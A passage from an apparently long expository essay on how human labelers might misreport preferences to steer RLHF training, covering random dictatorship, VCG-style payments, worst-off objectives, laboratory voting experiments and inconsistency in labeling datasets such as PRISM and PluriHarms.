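| Always gives the highest-scoring response | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Faces all pairs equally often, always picks the higher score | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Faces only A against B, follows the fitted probabilities | 2.40 | 2.58 |
| Faces all pairs equally often, follows the fitted probabilities | 2.47 | 2.20 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues have the first row in mind. Corollary 1 covers only the last row, where each query is as common in deployment as it was in training and the model picks each response as often as the fitted scores imply. In that row, the lie makes the model pick B over A more often (58% instead of 40%), but the model also picks C more often, and the minority loses more from this than it gains. In the third row, C is never an option, so the minority avoids that loss.

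The training formula given at the start multiplies the reward by β, so a larger β lets the trained model move further from the base model. With two equally likely candidates, the trained model follows the fitted probabilities when β is 1 and approaches the "always" rows as β grows. Developers who train harder for high reward therefore move further from the conditions of Corollary 1.

People who choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes sometimes pick the response they like less, so they could move the policy further by always picking their favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under these conditions exaggerating always benefits the labeler, and that exaggerating more benefits them more. The gain is small, at most 0.28 times the labeler's share of the data, or 0.00028 for one of 1,000 equal labelers.

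If everyone exaggerates to the limit, the model becomes a random dictatorship. In the earlier case, where 80% of labelers preferred A by a gap of 1 and 20% preferred B by a gap of 5, the pooled probability of A would rise from 59% to 80%, even though B is better on average. Under honest labeling, the minority had some extra weight because the majority labeled inconsistently.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' result concerns Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF, which estimate separate reward functions instead of pooling everyone's comparisons. A labeler can then falsely report preferences so strong that they count for far more than the labeler's share of the data. This is how one labeler in five could cut average welfare to a tenth of its maximum. In a pooled fit, no labeler can shift a choice frequency by more than their share.

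### What voting costs with real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated what a uniform random dictatorship would have cost in four sets of recorded choices:

- In the kidney data, people decided which of two patients should get a transplant, about 400 times each. The patients differed in features such as years of waiting and expected years of life gained.
- In the food-rescue data, 19 stakeholders in a charity called 412 Food Rescue each made 45 choices about which organization should receive a donation.
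- Moral Machine is an online experiment about whom a vehicle should spare in a crash. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept people with 100 to 500 responses and screened out bots.
- Community Alignment contains over 200,000 comparisons of language-model responses from more than 3,000 people in five countries. Of these people, 2,387 had made at least 20 comparisons. A text encoder reduced the responses to 15 interpretable features.

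They fitted each person's weights to that person's choices and treated the recorded queries as the ones the model would face. They could then compute every policy's impact exactly and compare its average welfare with the highest possible.

The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query, so 0.60 corresponds to an 80 to 20 split. Accuracy is the share of choices not used in the fitting that the fitted weights predicted correctly.

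| Dataset | Accuracy | Majority margin | Average welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food rescue | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The losses are far below the worst case in Proposition 3, and they rise as the margin falls. They are also smaller than they would be if every query mattered equally. In that case, a margin of 0.66 would mean a loss of 34%. The actual loss in the kidney data is less than half that, because people agree more on the queries that matter most to average welfare.

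Wojtowicz and colleagues explain the limited losses by noting that people in the kidney and food-rescue data mostly want the same things and differ in how much they want them. That doesn't explain the ranking in the table, since losses are larger for food rescue than for Community Alignment, where people's preferences differ in direction. People who all value need and proximity can still vote differently when the needier organization is further away.

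The Moral Machine figure deserves the least trust. The fitted weights correctly predicted only 60% of the choices left out of the fitting, and their predicted probabilities scored worse than assigning every choice a 50% chance. Noise in the estimates makes people look more divided than they are, which could inflate the loss. The estimates predict much better in the other three datasets. Wojtowicz and colleagues also checked whether utilities with squared terms would change their results. Adding these terms clearly improved the fit only for kidneys, and treating such utilities as linear reduced average welfare by between 0.9% and 4.0% across the four datasets.

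The benchmark is also biased towards people who choose consistently. Their fitted weights are larger, so they count for more in the average, whether they care more or just pay more attention. Part of the 26% welfare loss in Community Alignment may therefore be an artefact of the estimates.

All these calculations assume that the recorded choices are truthful. They estimate how much is lost by using a random dictatorship when everyone is honest, but not how much is lost by using the alternative when people lie. A developer needs both estimates to choose between them. In the first version of the paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that misreporting isn't a major issue for today's chatbots and would matter more once algorithms make decisions with higher stakes.

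In Community Alignment, some people end up worse off than under random choice whether the developer maximizes average welfare, pools the comparisons or uses a random dictatorship. When choices are nearly deterministic, welfare varies least from person to person under the random dictatorship in all four datasets, and pooled RLHF is a distant second. A truthful rule such as random dictatorship can therefore reduce inequality and still leave some people worse off than under random choice.

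Welfare floors do protect them. Wojtowicz and colleagues plot how much average welfare falls as the floors rise. They don't state a percentage, but they prove that each further increase in a floor lowers average welfare by at least as much as the one before. One option they suggest is to set each person's floor at what that person would get from a random dictatorship, so that nobody loses from the switch to a more efficient policy. The developer would then maximize average welfare subject to those floors, so intensities would count again and people could gain by exaggerating them.

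Floors also give people a reason to keep others out of the data. When Wojtowicz and colleagues removed a person whose floor was binding, everyone else's welfare rose because the policy could move back toward the policy with the highest average welfare.

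## Paying for truthful reports

Majority votes and random dictatorship remove the reward for exaggerating by ignoring how strongly people feel, but this lowers welfare when a few people care a great deal. A developer can instead take the strength of preferences into account and charge people for the influence they gain. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, work out such charges for the average objective. They imagine a company that trains one model for several paying clients with similar values but different priorities, such as departments of a firm or hospitals in a city.

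Each client is a group that reports a reward model and its number of members. Training maximizes the total reward of all members, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the base model. If influence is free, groups have a reason to lie. Suppose a group gets something from every response but more from some than from others. Sun and colleagues prove that it can then gain by marking down its least favourite response, whatever the other groups report, as long as the trained policy gives every response some chance. (If each group's rewards have to add up to 1, it also marks up its favourite.)

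### What each group owes

Write $w_j$ for the number of members in group j, $\hat u_j$ for the utility per member that it reports, and $D(\pi)$ for the penalty. What a policy is worth to everyone except group i is then

$$W_{-i}(\pi) = \sum_{j \ne i} w_j\, \hat u_j(\pi) - D(\pi)$$

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the developer trains on all the reports, and $\hat\pi_{-i}$ the policy it would have trained without group i. Group i pays

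$$p_i = W_{-i}(\hat\pi_{-i}) - W_{-i}(\hat\pi)$$

Each group pays for the loss its participation imposes on the others. The payment is never negative, because $\hat\pi_{-i}$ is the best policy for the others. This payment rule extends the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, a standard tool of auction theory, to an objective with a penalty.

To see why honesty is now optimal, subtract the payment from what the policy is truly worth to group i:

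$$w_i u_i(\hat\pi) - p_i = \big[\, w_i u_i(\hat\pi) + W_{-i}(\hat\pi) \,\big] - W_{-i}(\hat\pi_{-i})$$

Group i can't affect the last term, which depends only on other groups' reports. The developer maximizes the part in brackets when group i is honest, so a lie can only make the developer maximize something worse for the group.

The two labelers from the first counterexample show how this works if we leave out the penalty. Labeler 1 gets 0.5 from response a and 0.75 from b, while labeler 2 gets 0.5 from a and nothing from b. If both are honest, training selects a. Labeler 2 would have got a anyway, so labeler 1 owes nothing and keeps its 0.5. If labeler 1 claims that a is worth nothing, training selects b and labeler 2 loses 0.5. Labeler 1 then gets 0.75 but pays 0.5, leaving it with 0.25.

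Honest people may owe money too. Without labeler 2, training would have selected b, which is worth 0.25 more to labeler 1 than the chosen policy, so labeler 2 pays 0.25. The chosen policy has the best possible average welfare, whereas no strategyproof method without payments can guarantee more than 1/k of that. But although the policy serves both labelers equally well, labeler 2 ends up with half as much as labeler 1 after the payment.

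The developer has little freedom in choosing a payment rule. Sun and colleagues prove that, with the usual penalty, any other rule that makes honesty optimal can differ from theirs only by an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect. For example, a developer could give every group a fixed discount but couldn't reduce the extra charge for extra influence.

### Errors in the estimated rewards

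Developers work with estimates of people's rewards. If the reward the developer uses is within $\varepsilon$ of the reward the group reported for every possible response, the group can gain at most $2 w_i \varepsilon$ by misreporting its reward model. The factor of 2 is there because the developer might undervalue the best policy by $\varepsilon$ per member and overvalue a worse one by $\varepsilon$ per member. For a group of $w_i = 20$ members with rewards between 0 and 1 and errors of up to 0.05, the limit is 2 in total, or 0.1 per member. Keeping the error within $\varepsilon$ for every response is hard, because a reward model that is accurate on typical text can be badly wrong about unusual responses.

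*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) shows that asking more questions tightens the limit on what people can gain by misreporting. A planner divides resources among people whose costs depend on several features. The planner asks each person K pairwise questions, estimates their costs from the answers and then applies VCG payments. With high probability, no one can gain more by misreporting than an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so asking four times as many questions halves the limit. An honest person may lose by taking part, but by no more than the same amount.

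This guarantee covers any pattern of false answers, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a liar answers consistently with one set of false utilities. The planner also chooses questions that are as informative as possible. With ten features, 55 different pairs are enough if the planner repeats them. Landolt and colleagues tested the method in a simulated electricity market, not in language-model training.

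These payment schemes assume that the planner knows how consistently each person chooses. Without that knowledge, a developer could mistake careful labeling for strong preferences, and so give careful labelers more influence and charge them more.

### An experiment with simulated lies

Sun and colleagues tested their payments with Llama-2 7B, a small open model Meta released in 2023. When the model acted as an assistant, one group valued harmlessness and the other humour. When it summarised Reddit posts, one group valued faithfulness to the post and the other overall quality. The groups' sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. To avoid training a new model for every possible report, they trained one model per reward, blended the models' parameters in different proportions, and chose the blend that scored best according to the reports.

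Group 1 tried two simple lies, either overstating its size or subtracting some of the other group's reward from its own. With the second lie, a group that wanted harmlessness would pretend to dislike humour. Without payments, both lies could get group 1 a model it valued more. With payments, at all the group sizes, group 1 did best by reporting truthfully, because lying raised its payment by at least as much as the value it gained from the model.

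A further simulation with three groups shows how large the effects can be. The groups had 4, 5 and 3 members and valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The table gives the results when group 1 overstated its size and the others were honest.

| Size group 1 claims | Value to group 1 | Total welfare | Group 1 pays | Left after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | 1.05 | 6.94 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
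| 8 | 3.54 | 4.68 | 5.37 | −1.83 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 |

Group 1 claimed to be three times its actual size. It got everything it wanted and the other groups got nothing, but the payment it had to make was larger than its gain.

Payments discourage small lies much less than large ones. In 100,000 randomly generated cases with five groups and ten responses, group 1 marked its favourite response up by 0.001 and its least favourite down by the same amount. The group would have gained about 0.001 from this without payments, but lost only about 0.00001 with them. Doubling the lie nearly quadrupled that loss. A group that finds it slightly inconvenient to work out its exact preferences therefore has little financial reason to do so, although small inaccuracies also do little harm.

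Llama-2 is now old, and a newer model might combine harmlessness and humour with less conflict, which would leave less to gain from lying. The success of the payments doesn't depend on the model. The theorem guarantees that no group can gain by lying when the training rule and the payment formula use the same blends and scores, as they did here. The experiment adds an estimate of how much groups could gain by lying if they didn't have to pay for influence. No people took part, and the lies were simulated by changing numbers in a calculation.

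### Why payments fail under the worst-off objective

The developer calculates a group's payment by removing that group's term from a sum. Sun and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for MaxMin-RLHF, because its objective isn't a sum. They don't settle whether a different payment could make MaxMin-RLHF truthful, but the two-response example shows that no payment can do so in general.

Suppose response A is worth c to group 1 in money, so its utility is cp when the policy picks A with probability p. Group 2 again gets 1 − p. The worst-off objective makes the two equal, which gives

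$$p = \frac{1}{1+c}$$

The more group 1 values A, the less often it gets A. It gets A half the time when c is 1 and a quarter of the time when c is 3.

Suppose the developer charges one amount for reporting 1 and another for reporting 3. Reporting 1 brings an extra quarter of the probability. A group whose true c is 3 values that quarter at 0.75, so it will be honest only if reporting 1 costs at least 0.75 more than reporting 3. But a group whose true c is 1 values it at only 0.25, so it will be honest only if the difference is at most 0.25. No pair of charges meets both conditions.

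The same argument works for any low value L and high value H. Adding the two honesty conditions makes the payments cancel out and leaves

$$(H - L)\,\big(p(H) - p(L)\big) \ \ge\ 0$$

So truthful payments are possible only if a group's share never falls as its value rises. This requirement is the simplest case of cycle monotonicity, a condition Sun and colleagues take from Jean-Charles Rochet. The full condition covers chains of possible lies of any length, and truthful payments exist exactly when a training method meets it.

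Even slight hedging over the weights breaks the condition here. Suppose group 1's weight can lie anywhere within r of one half. At r = 0, training always picks A if c is above 1 and B if c is below 1, so group 1's share never falls as c rises, and payments work. At r = 0.1, training makes the two utilities equal whenever c is between 0.67 and 1.5, and group 1's share falls from 60% to 40% as c rises across that range. The range shrinks as r gets smaller, but it exists whenever r is above zero.

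### Regret helps until there is a compromise

Minimizing worst-case regret makes payments possible in the two-response example. Group 1's shortfall from its best outcome is c(1 − p) and group 2's is p, so training sets

$$p = \frac{c}{1+c}$$

A payment of ln(1 + c) − c/(1 + c) makes truthful reporting optimal for group 1. The payment rises with c, from about 0.19 when c is 1 to about 0.64 when c is 3.

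Adding the compromise C removes this advantage. Suppose group 1 gets 1 from A, 0 from B and either 0.6 or 0.7 from C, while group 2 gets 0, 1 and 0.6. If group 1 reports 0.6 for C, training always picks C. If it reports 0.7, group 2 appears worse off under C, so training picks B one time in eleven to help group 2. Group 1 therefore gets C less often when it reports valuing C more. Reporting 0.6 instead of 0.7 gains 0.064 for a group whose true value is 0.7, and 0.055 for one whose true value is 0.6. To make truthful reporting best for both, the extra charge for reporting 0.6 would have to be at least 0.064 and at most 0.055, which is impossible.

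As in the original compromise example, maximizing the lowest utility gives the same policy, so payments fail there too. A theorem Kevin Roberts published in 1979 gives a more general reason. If at least three outcomes are possible and people can value them in any way, payments can make a rule that doesn't use chance truthful only if the rule maximizes a weighted sum of people's values, possibly with a fixed bonus for some outcomes. The weights can't depend on what people report, but an objective that favours the worst-off changes them in response to reports.

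These arguments assume that groups can put a price on any policy, that an extra dollar is always worth the same to them, and that the developer can compare utilities across groups by measuring them in money. They also assume that one report determines both how well off a group looks and how much influence it gets. If an independent audit set the weights beforehand, the payments for the average objective would still induce truthful reports.

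### The largest load

Computer scientists have long studied a similar conflict in scheduling. In 1999, Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen asked how to divide tasks among machines when only each machine's owner knows how long that machine would take to do each task. The planner can pay the owners and wants the last machine to finish as early as possible, which means minimizing the largest load.

VCG payments make the owners honest, but only if the planner minimizes the total working time instead of the time until the last machine finishes. Suppose one machine needs 1 hour for each of ten tasks, and nine other machines need 1.01 hours for each. Minimizing the total gives all ten tasks to the fastest machine, which takes 10 hours. Giving each machine one task would finish them all in 1.01 hours.

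Nisan and Ronen showed that no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee a finishing time of less than twice the minimum. They conjectured that the best factor such a rule can guarantee is the number of machines. In *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2020), Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács reported that the known lower bounds were still small constants. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023) proved the full conjecture. With ten machines, even the best deterministic truthful rule can therefore take up to ten times as long as necessary, even with payments.

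The theorem doesn't apply directly to RLHF, because a machine's owner is affected only by the tasks assigned to that machine, whereas in RLHF every group gets the same policy. But it shows that payments that don't worsen the outcome when the objective is a total can still allow very poor results for whoever carries the largest load.

### Truthful rules close to the minimum

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) seems to avoid this difficulty. Labelers assign a probability to each possible answer, and the developer combines these probabilities, for example by taking the lowest one that anyone gives each answer and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

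This minimum rule is easy to manipulate. Suppose one labeler gives two answers 60% and 40%, while everyone else gives them 20% and 80%. The lowest figures are 20% and 40%, which rescale to a combined opinion of about 33% and 67%. If the lone labeler instead reports about 87% and 13%, the combined opinion becomes 60% and 40%, which is what that labeler believes.

To prevent this, Park and colleagues measure each labeler's loss by the distance between their opinion and the combined one. The developer picks the combined opinion with the smallest total distance and charges each labeler for the extra distance they impose on others. Because the objective is again a sum, labelers do best by reporting honestly. Park and colleagues show that a family of rules, including some as close to the minimum rule as the developer likes, minimizes total distance under a suitable definition of distance.

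However, the definition changes with the rule. Close to the minimum rule, a labeler's loss grows very rapidly when the combined opinion gives an answer more probability than the labeler thinks it deserves. The protection for dissatisfied people thus comes from an assumption about how they feel. If they mind all departures from their opinion equally, or want their favourite answer to get as much probability as possible, the charges are wrong and honest reporting may not be their best strategy. Park and colleagues tested reward models and summaries, but not the payments.

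### Obstacles to charging people

The formula requires training a separate policy without each group, so with ten groups the developer has to train eleven models. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The first is to use checkpoints saved while training the main model. This requires no extra training, but a group's report affects those checkpoints, so the group could use its report to lower its own payment. The second is to train the extra models only briefly. A group can't influence a model trained without it, so honesty remains optimal, but the payment may turn negative and leave the developer owing money. Both the formula and the second shortcut assume that the main model is the best possible for the reports, which real training doesn't ensure.

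Payments don't stop people from lying together. Suppose three labelers each gain 1 from response a and two each gain 1 from b. If everyone reports honestly, a wins by 3 to 2. If the two who prefer b each claim that it is worth 10, b wins by 20 to 3, and it would still win by 10 to 3 if only one of them took part. Since neither changes the result alone, neither pays anything. In the clients' case, two small groups could do the same by overstating their sizes.

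Payments can also fail to keep reports truthful when labelers differ in wealth. Suppose the developer charges the first two labelers $100 per unit of utility. Labeler 1's lie costs it $50. If labeler 1 is rich and would pay $1,000 for a unit of utility, the 0.25 units it gains by lying are worth $250, so it gains more than it loses. If labeler 2 is poor and would pay only $20 per unit, response a is worth $10 to it, but an honest report costs it $25, so it would do better to claim that it doesn't care.

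Asking people to state their values in dollars would restore honest reporting, but it would favour the rich. Labeler 1 is willing to pay up to $250 to have b instead of a, while labeler 2 is willing to pay only up to $10 to have a instead of b. Training would select b, labeler 1 would pay $10, and labeler 2 would get nothing from the policy.

Many people who supply preferences don't pay anything. Users would probably stop clicking a thumbs-down button if they were billed for it. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the costs through taxes, or that a company could adjust what it pays its labelers. Paying labelers a fixed fee minus the charge would preserve the incentives. But a contractor who never uses the model has no stake in the policy and can avoid any charge by reporting no preference. That report would be honest, but it wouldn't help the developer. Kleine Buening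 and colleagues say payments are often impractical and design their median method to work without them. The case for payments is strongest when a few organizations of similar wealth already buy the model together.

### Paying in influence

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, also consider billing too complicated and reward honest labelers with future influence. In each round, labelers state the probability that one response is better than another, and the developer trains on the weighted average. The developer then releases the model, observes which response customers prefer, and updates each labeler's weight:

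$$w_i \ \leftarrow\ w_i\,(1 - \alpha\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the average squared difference between the labeler's stated probabilities and the outcomes, which count as 1 or 0, and α sets how fast the weights change.

Squared error rewards people for stating what they believe. A labeler who thinks a response has a 70% chance of being preferred expects an error of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they claim to be certain. For five labelers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. If the labelers' beliefs are accurate, an honest labeler would finish with about three times the weight of one who always claimed certainty. Hao and Duan also prove that the developer's average error approaches that of the best labeler as the number of rounds grows, which doesn't happen with a plain average or a median.

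The proof of honesty assumes that labelers want as much total weight as possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people care about the policy itself. A labeler who cares about the policy could build up weight by reporting honestly, then exaggerate in the last round, when there is no future influence to lose. The assumption also explains why Hao and Duan find that medians encourage lying, although medians are strategyproof on a single scale. Their labelers want their own number to be the median, whatever it is.

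Where tastes differ, labelers in the minority can lose influence quickly. Suppose 80% of customers prefer concise answers. A labeler who predicts 80% has an expected error of 0.16, while a minority labeler who reports a 10% preference for concise answers has an expected error of 0.65. The minority labeler can keep their influence only by predicting what the majority wants. Hao and Duan's simulations generated both the labelers' preferences and the correct answers at random.

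## Whether people exaggerate in practice

Researchers can prove that a labeler could gain by lying, and they can simulate the effect of a lie they have chosen. But whether real labelers lie depends on whether they can work out which lie would help them, supply enough labels to affect the trained model, and care enough about that model to bother.

### What a labeler needs in order to gain

A labeler has a reason to lie if the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

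$$q\,G - (1-q)\,L > c$$

Here q is the chance that the lie works, G is what the labeler then gains, L is what they lose if it backfires, and c covers the extra effort and the risk of getting caught.

To estimate q, a labeler needs to know how the developer combines reports, because the same lie can help under one objective and hurt under another. They also need some idea of what others will report. In the compromise example, group 1 gained 0.036 by reporting C as 0.5 while group 2 was honest. But if group 2 also understates C, reporting it as 0.45, group 1's lie makes training drop C, and group 1 gets 0.5 instead of the 0.522 it would have got by being honest. Ignoring other drawbacks, group 1 can expect to gain from the lie if it thinks there is more than a 37% chance that group 2 is honest.

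A labeler must also recognize which comparisons matter. Someone who wants a model to discuss immigration differently may see very few relevant comparisons. Real raters would have to guess which notes to mark down, while the simulated raters who blocked Community Notes did not have to.

A labeler also needs to supply enough of the data for exaggeration to be worthwhile. Suppose a contractor supplies 500 of a million pooled comparisons. Under the conditions that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, a labeler gains at most 0.28 times their share of the data by exaggerating, so this contractor gains at most 0.00014 units of utility. Even if the contractor would pay $1,000 for one unit, the lie is worth at most 14 cents. The same contractor could have much more influence if the developer estimated each person's utilities separately, or put the contractor in a small group and trained the model to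 favour the worst-off group.

Finally, the labeler needs a stake in the policy. A contractor who never uses the model gains nothing by steering it. But if a platform drops workers whose answers look unusual, the contractor may misreport by giving the answers the platform seems to expect. This hides disagreement, whereas strategic labelers usually exaggerate it.

The table gives a rough idea of how these conditions would apply to three kinds of participant.

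| | Paid contractor | Organized interest group | Organization that shares a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the training rule | Rarely | If the developer publishes it | Usually, as a client |
| Can predict other reports | Hardly | Partly, and can coordinate its members | Often, if it knows its partners |
| Recognizes the items that matter | Sometimes | Yes, on its own issue | Yes |
| Controls enough labels | Rarely | If the developer accepts volunteers | Yes, it supplies its group's data |
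| Has a stake in the policy | Little or none | A strong one on a few topics | A strong one on many topics |

The organization has the best opportunity to exaggerate, but its partners know who it is and can check some of its claims, such as how many users it has. An interest group in an open consultation is harder to hold to account because its members can pose as unconnected individuals.

### Laboratory votes under averages and medians

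Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, ran an experiment that met all these conditions. They had 135 students at the University of Cyprus vote in groups of five on a number from 1 to 100. Each student had an ideal number and earned 100 points minus the distance between that number and the group's result. Most sessions lasted 80 rounds, with new groups and new ideals each round. The students received €5 plus €1 for every 80 points they earned in ten randomly chosen rounds, for an average of €15.10. They could see everyone's ideals, watch the votes change and check what they would earn if voting stopped then.

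Each third of the students voted under a different rule. One rule took the mean of the five votes, another dropped the highest and lowest before averaging, and the last took the median.

Dropping the extreme votes removes the incentive to exaggerate only for the people with the outermost ideals, and only while everyone else votes honestly. Suppose the ideals are 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85 on a scale from 0 to 100. If everyone votes honestly, the trimmed mean discards the 5 and the 85 and averages the rest to get 35. The person at 85 can't raise this by voting 100, because that vote would be discarded too. But if the person at 65 votes 100, that vote is discarded instead of the 85, and the result rises to 41.7. The person at 85 then has a reason to exaggerate as well, since a second vote of 100 raises the result to 46.7.

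Louis and colleagues prove that, under either kind of mean, if no group of voters can gain by changing their votes together, then everyone whose ideal differs from the result is voting for one end of the scale or the other. The table shows what this implies for the five ideals above. The last two columns show how far the strategic result is from people's ideals.

| Rule | Result if honest | Result if strategic | Total distance | Largest distance |
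|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 39 | 40 | 145 | 45 |
| Trimmed mean | 35 | 33 | 138 | 52 |
| Median | 25 | 25 | 130 | 60 |

Under the mean, everyone exaggerates, but the result moves by only one point because exaggerations in opposite directions nearly cancel out. Trimming reduces the total distance but leaves the person at 85 further from the result. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris note in *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (2023), the published version of the study, that trimming promotes efficiency more generally. In this example, a developer who wanted to protect the worst-off might prefer the mean of greatly exaggerated votes to the median of honest ones.

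The students behaved much as the theory predicts. Most votes under the mean and the trimmed mean were at one end of the scale, while votes under the median were much less polarized. The table gives average distances in points.

| | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a student's vote to their ideal | 20.3 | 19.5 | 12.5 |
| The same, for the student with the middle ideal | 17.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
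| From the result to the honest result | 8.5 | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| From the result to the middle ideal | 17.0 | 13.3 | 2.3 |

Overall, honesty differed only slightly between the mean and the trimmed mean, and the difference was not statistically significant. Results under both rules were closer to the fully strategic prediction than to the honest one. When Louis and colleagues used both predictions to explain the results, the strategic one received 77% of the weight.

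Even under the median, the two students with the most extreme ideals voted about 19 points away from those ideals. Their votes rarely affected the result, so they had little to gain or lose by misreporting. So some false reports are careless or arbitrary, and counting them all as strategic would overstate how much people respond to incentives. In another laboratory experiment, published in 2021, Puppe and Rollmann also found significantly more sincere voting under the median than under the mean.

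These students had advantages that few labelers have. A screen calculated the effect of every vote, each student controlled a fifth of the votes, and the group had only one number to decide. Louis and colleagues also chose ideals for which the rules should give different results, so the distances in the table are not typical of groups. None of the three rules was a worst-off objective.

### Opposing an option that will win anyway

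Rules that favour the least satisfied create another opportunity to gain by misreporting, as in the earlier example of the labeler who falsely disowned response A. Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, study voters who oppose an option they like because they expect it to win without them. They then look less satisfied than they are, and a fair rule gives them more weight on other issues.

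In their example, three voters decide two issues. All three want option a on the first issue, but on the second they want x, y and z respectively. A rule that maximizes the lowest number of wins might choose a and x, which gives voter 1 two wins and the others one each. If voter 2 claims not to want a, the rule chooses a and y, because each voter then appears to have one win, although voter 2 really has two.

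Voter 3 has the same temptation. If voters 2 and 3 both claim to prefer option b on the first issue, the rule can choose b and x, which appears to give every voter one win. Option a then loses although all three voters wanted it, and voters 2 and 3 win on neither issue. They would have won one each if they had both reported honestly.

Lackner and colleagues examine two broad families of rules that together include average welfare, the worst-off objective and many compromises. Voters can gain by free-riding under every rule in these families except the one that maximizes total wins. Under leximin, free-riding never harms the voter who does it, provided the popular option still wins. A voter who misjudges that option's support has no such guarantee.

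Free-riding can backfire when a group decides issues one at a time. In an example from Lackner and colleagues, five voters settle five issues in order. At each step, the rule raises the lowest number of wins any voter has so far, if it can, and breaks ties in favour of option a. The table shows what happens if voter 1 falsely supports b on the second issue.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 | Issue 5 | Voter 1's true wins |
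|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 wants | b | a | b | b | b | |
| Result if voter 1 is honest | a | a | a | b | b | 3 |
| Result if voter 1 free-rides | a | a | b | a | a | 2 |

The lie makes voter 1 look badly served after the second issue, so the rule helps voter 1 on the third. Voters 1, 2 and 3 are then tied for last place, and no option on the fourth or fifth issue would help all three, so option a wins both by default. If voter 1 had been honest, they would have been alone in last place before the fourth issue and would have won the last two.

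How often this happens depends on the rule and the voters. In simulations, Lackner and colleagues found that free-riding helped voters more often than it hurt them, but the risk of harm was significant. They also proved that it can be computationally hard to tell whether free-riding will help, even when knowing every vote on every issue. Such proofs concern the hardest cases, so a group with good software might still find a lie that helps it in an ordinary case.

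A developer who retrains a model repeatedly, each time giving more weight to groups that did badly in earlier rounds, would be using something like a one-at-a-time rule. A group could falsely claim to dislike the polite answers everyone else wants, hoping for more say over political topics later. But it would have to lie before knowing what the later rounds would cover, an uncertainty it wouldn't face if the model were trained on all topics at once.

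### Looking for strategy in labeling data

In the first version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues expected misreporting, which was not yet a major issue for chatbots, to matter more once the people affected by algorithms argue openly about how those algorithms should behave. This fits the conditions above, since open conflict would give more people a stake and a reason to organize. But they make this judgment while introducing their theory and offer no measurements to support it. An and Du list robustness to strategic manipulation as an open problem for systems that learn how to combine preferences.

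The Cyprus votes show that people exaggerate when the reward is obvious, but not whether anyone has done so to steer a deployed language model. This is hard to tell from labeling data, which records what people chose but not why. Ghafouri and colleagues' findings on inconsistent answers in two datasets have little to do with strategy, though such inconsistency might look like a clue.

PRISM, which collected people's ratings of chatbot responses, found 683 cases in which someone had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 20% of them, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request worded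 differently.

People have no obvious way to gain by contradicting themselves like this. Ghafouri and colleagues sort the contradictions in PRISM into four types. Some people have no real opinion, some form one on the spot, some misunderstand the task, and a few have a genuine opinion that hasn't settled. The scheme has no category for lying, so a strategic answer would end up in one of the four.

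The researchers used a different measure to find that filtering changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random selections of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings varied about as much within a theme as in a random selection.

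This ratio can be high for someone with clear and stable views. A person who rates every prompt about computer security at 100 has a ratio of 0 for that theme. Another person who rates requests to steal passwords at 100 and requests to learn about software flaws at 10 could repeat every rating exactly and still appear much less consistent.

People with below-median ratios, the more consistent half, rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than those with above-median ratios. This difference is the 13-point shift mentioned earlier. If both halves supplied equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The difference could come from carelessness or from a campaign by the less consistent half to make models more permissive. A person who answers at random averages about 50, so if attentive people average more than that,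 careless people will look lenient. Age, education and political views explained very little of the inconsistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five people. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reversed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Removing a random half would be a useful comparison, because that alone would probably change some close verdicts.

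Filtering by consistency could favour some liars. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person with a utility gap of 1 gives the same answer to a repeated question 61% of the time. If they pretend the gap is 2, which gains influence under an average objective, they repeat themselves 79% of the time and look more reliable. If they divide the gap by 3, which can help under a worst-off objective, the figure falls to 51% and they appear to be guessing. A developer who dropped inconsistent people would keep the liar who inflates the gap and remove the one who shrinks it, along with honest people who have weak preferences.

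Free-riders might be easier to spot, because they reject responses that almost everyone else likes. But some people honestly dislike popular responses, and they are often the people a worst-off objective is meant to protect.

### An experiment to compare the objectives

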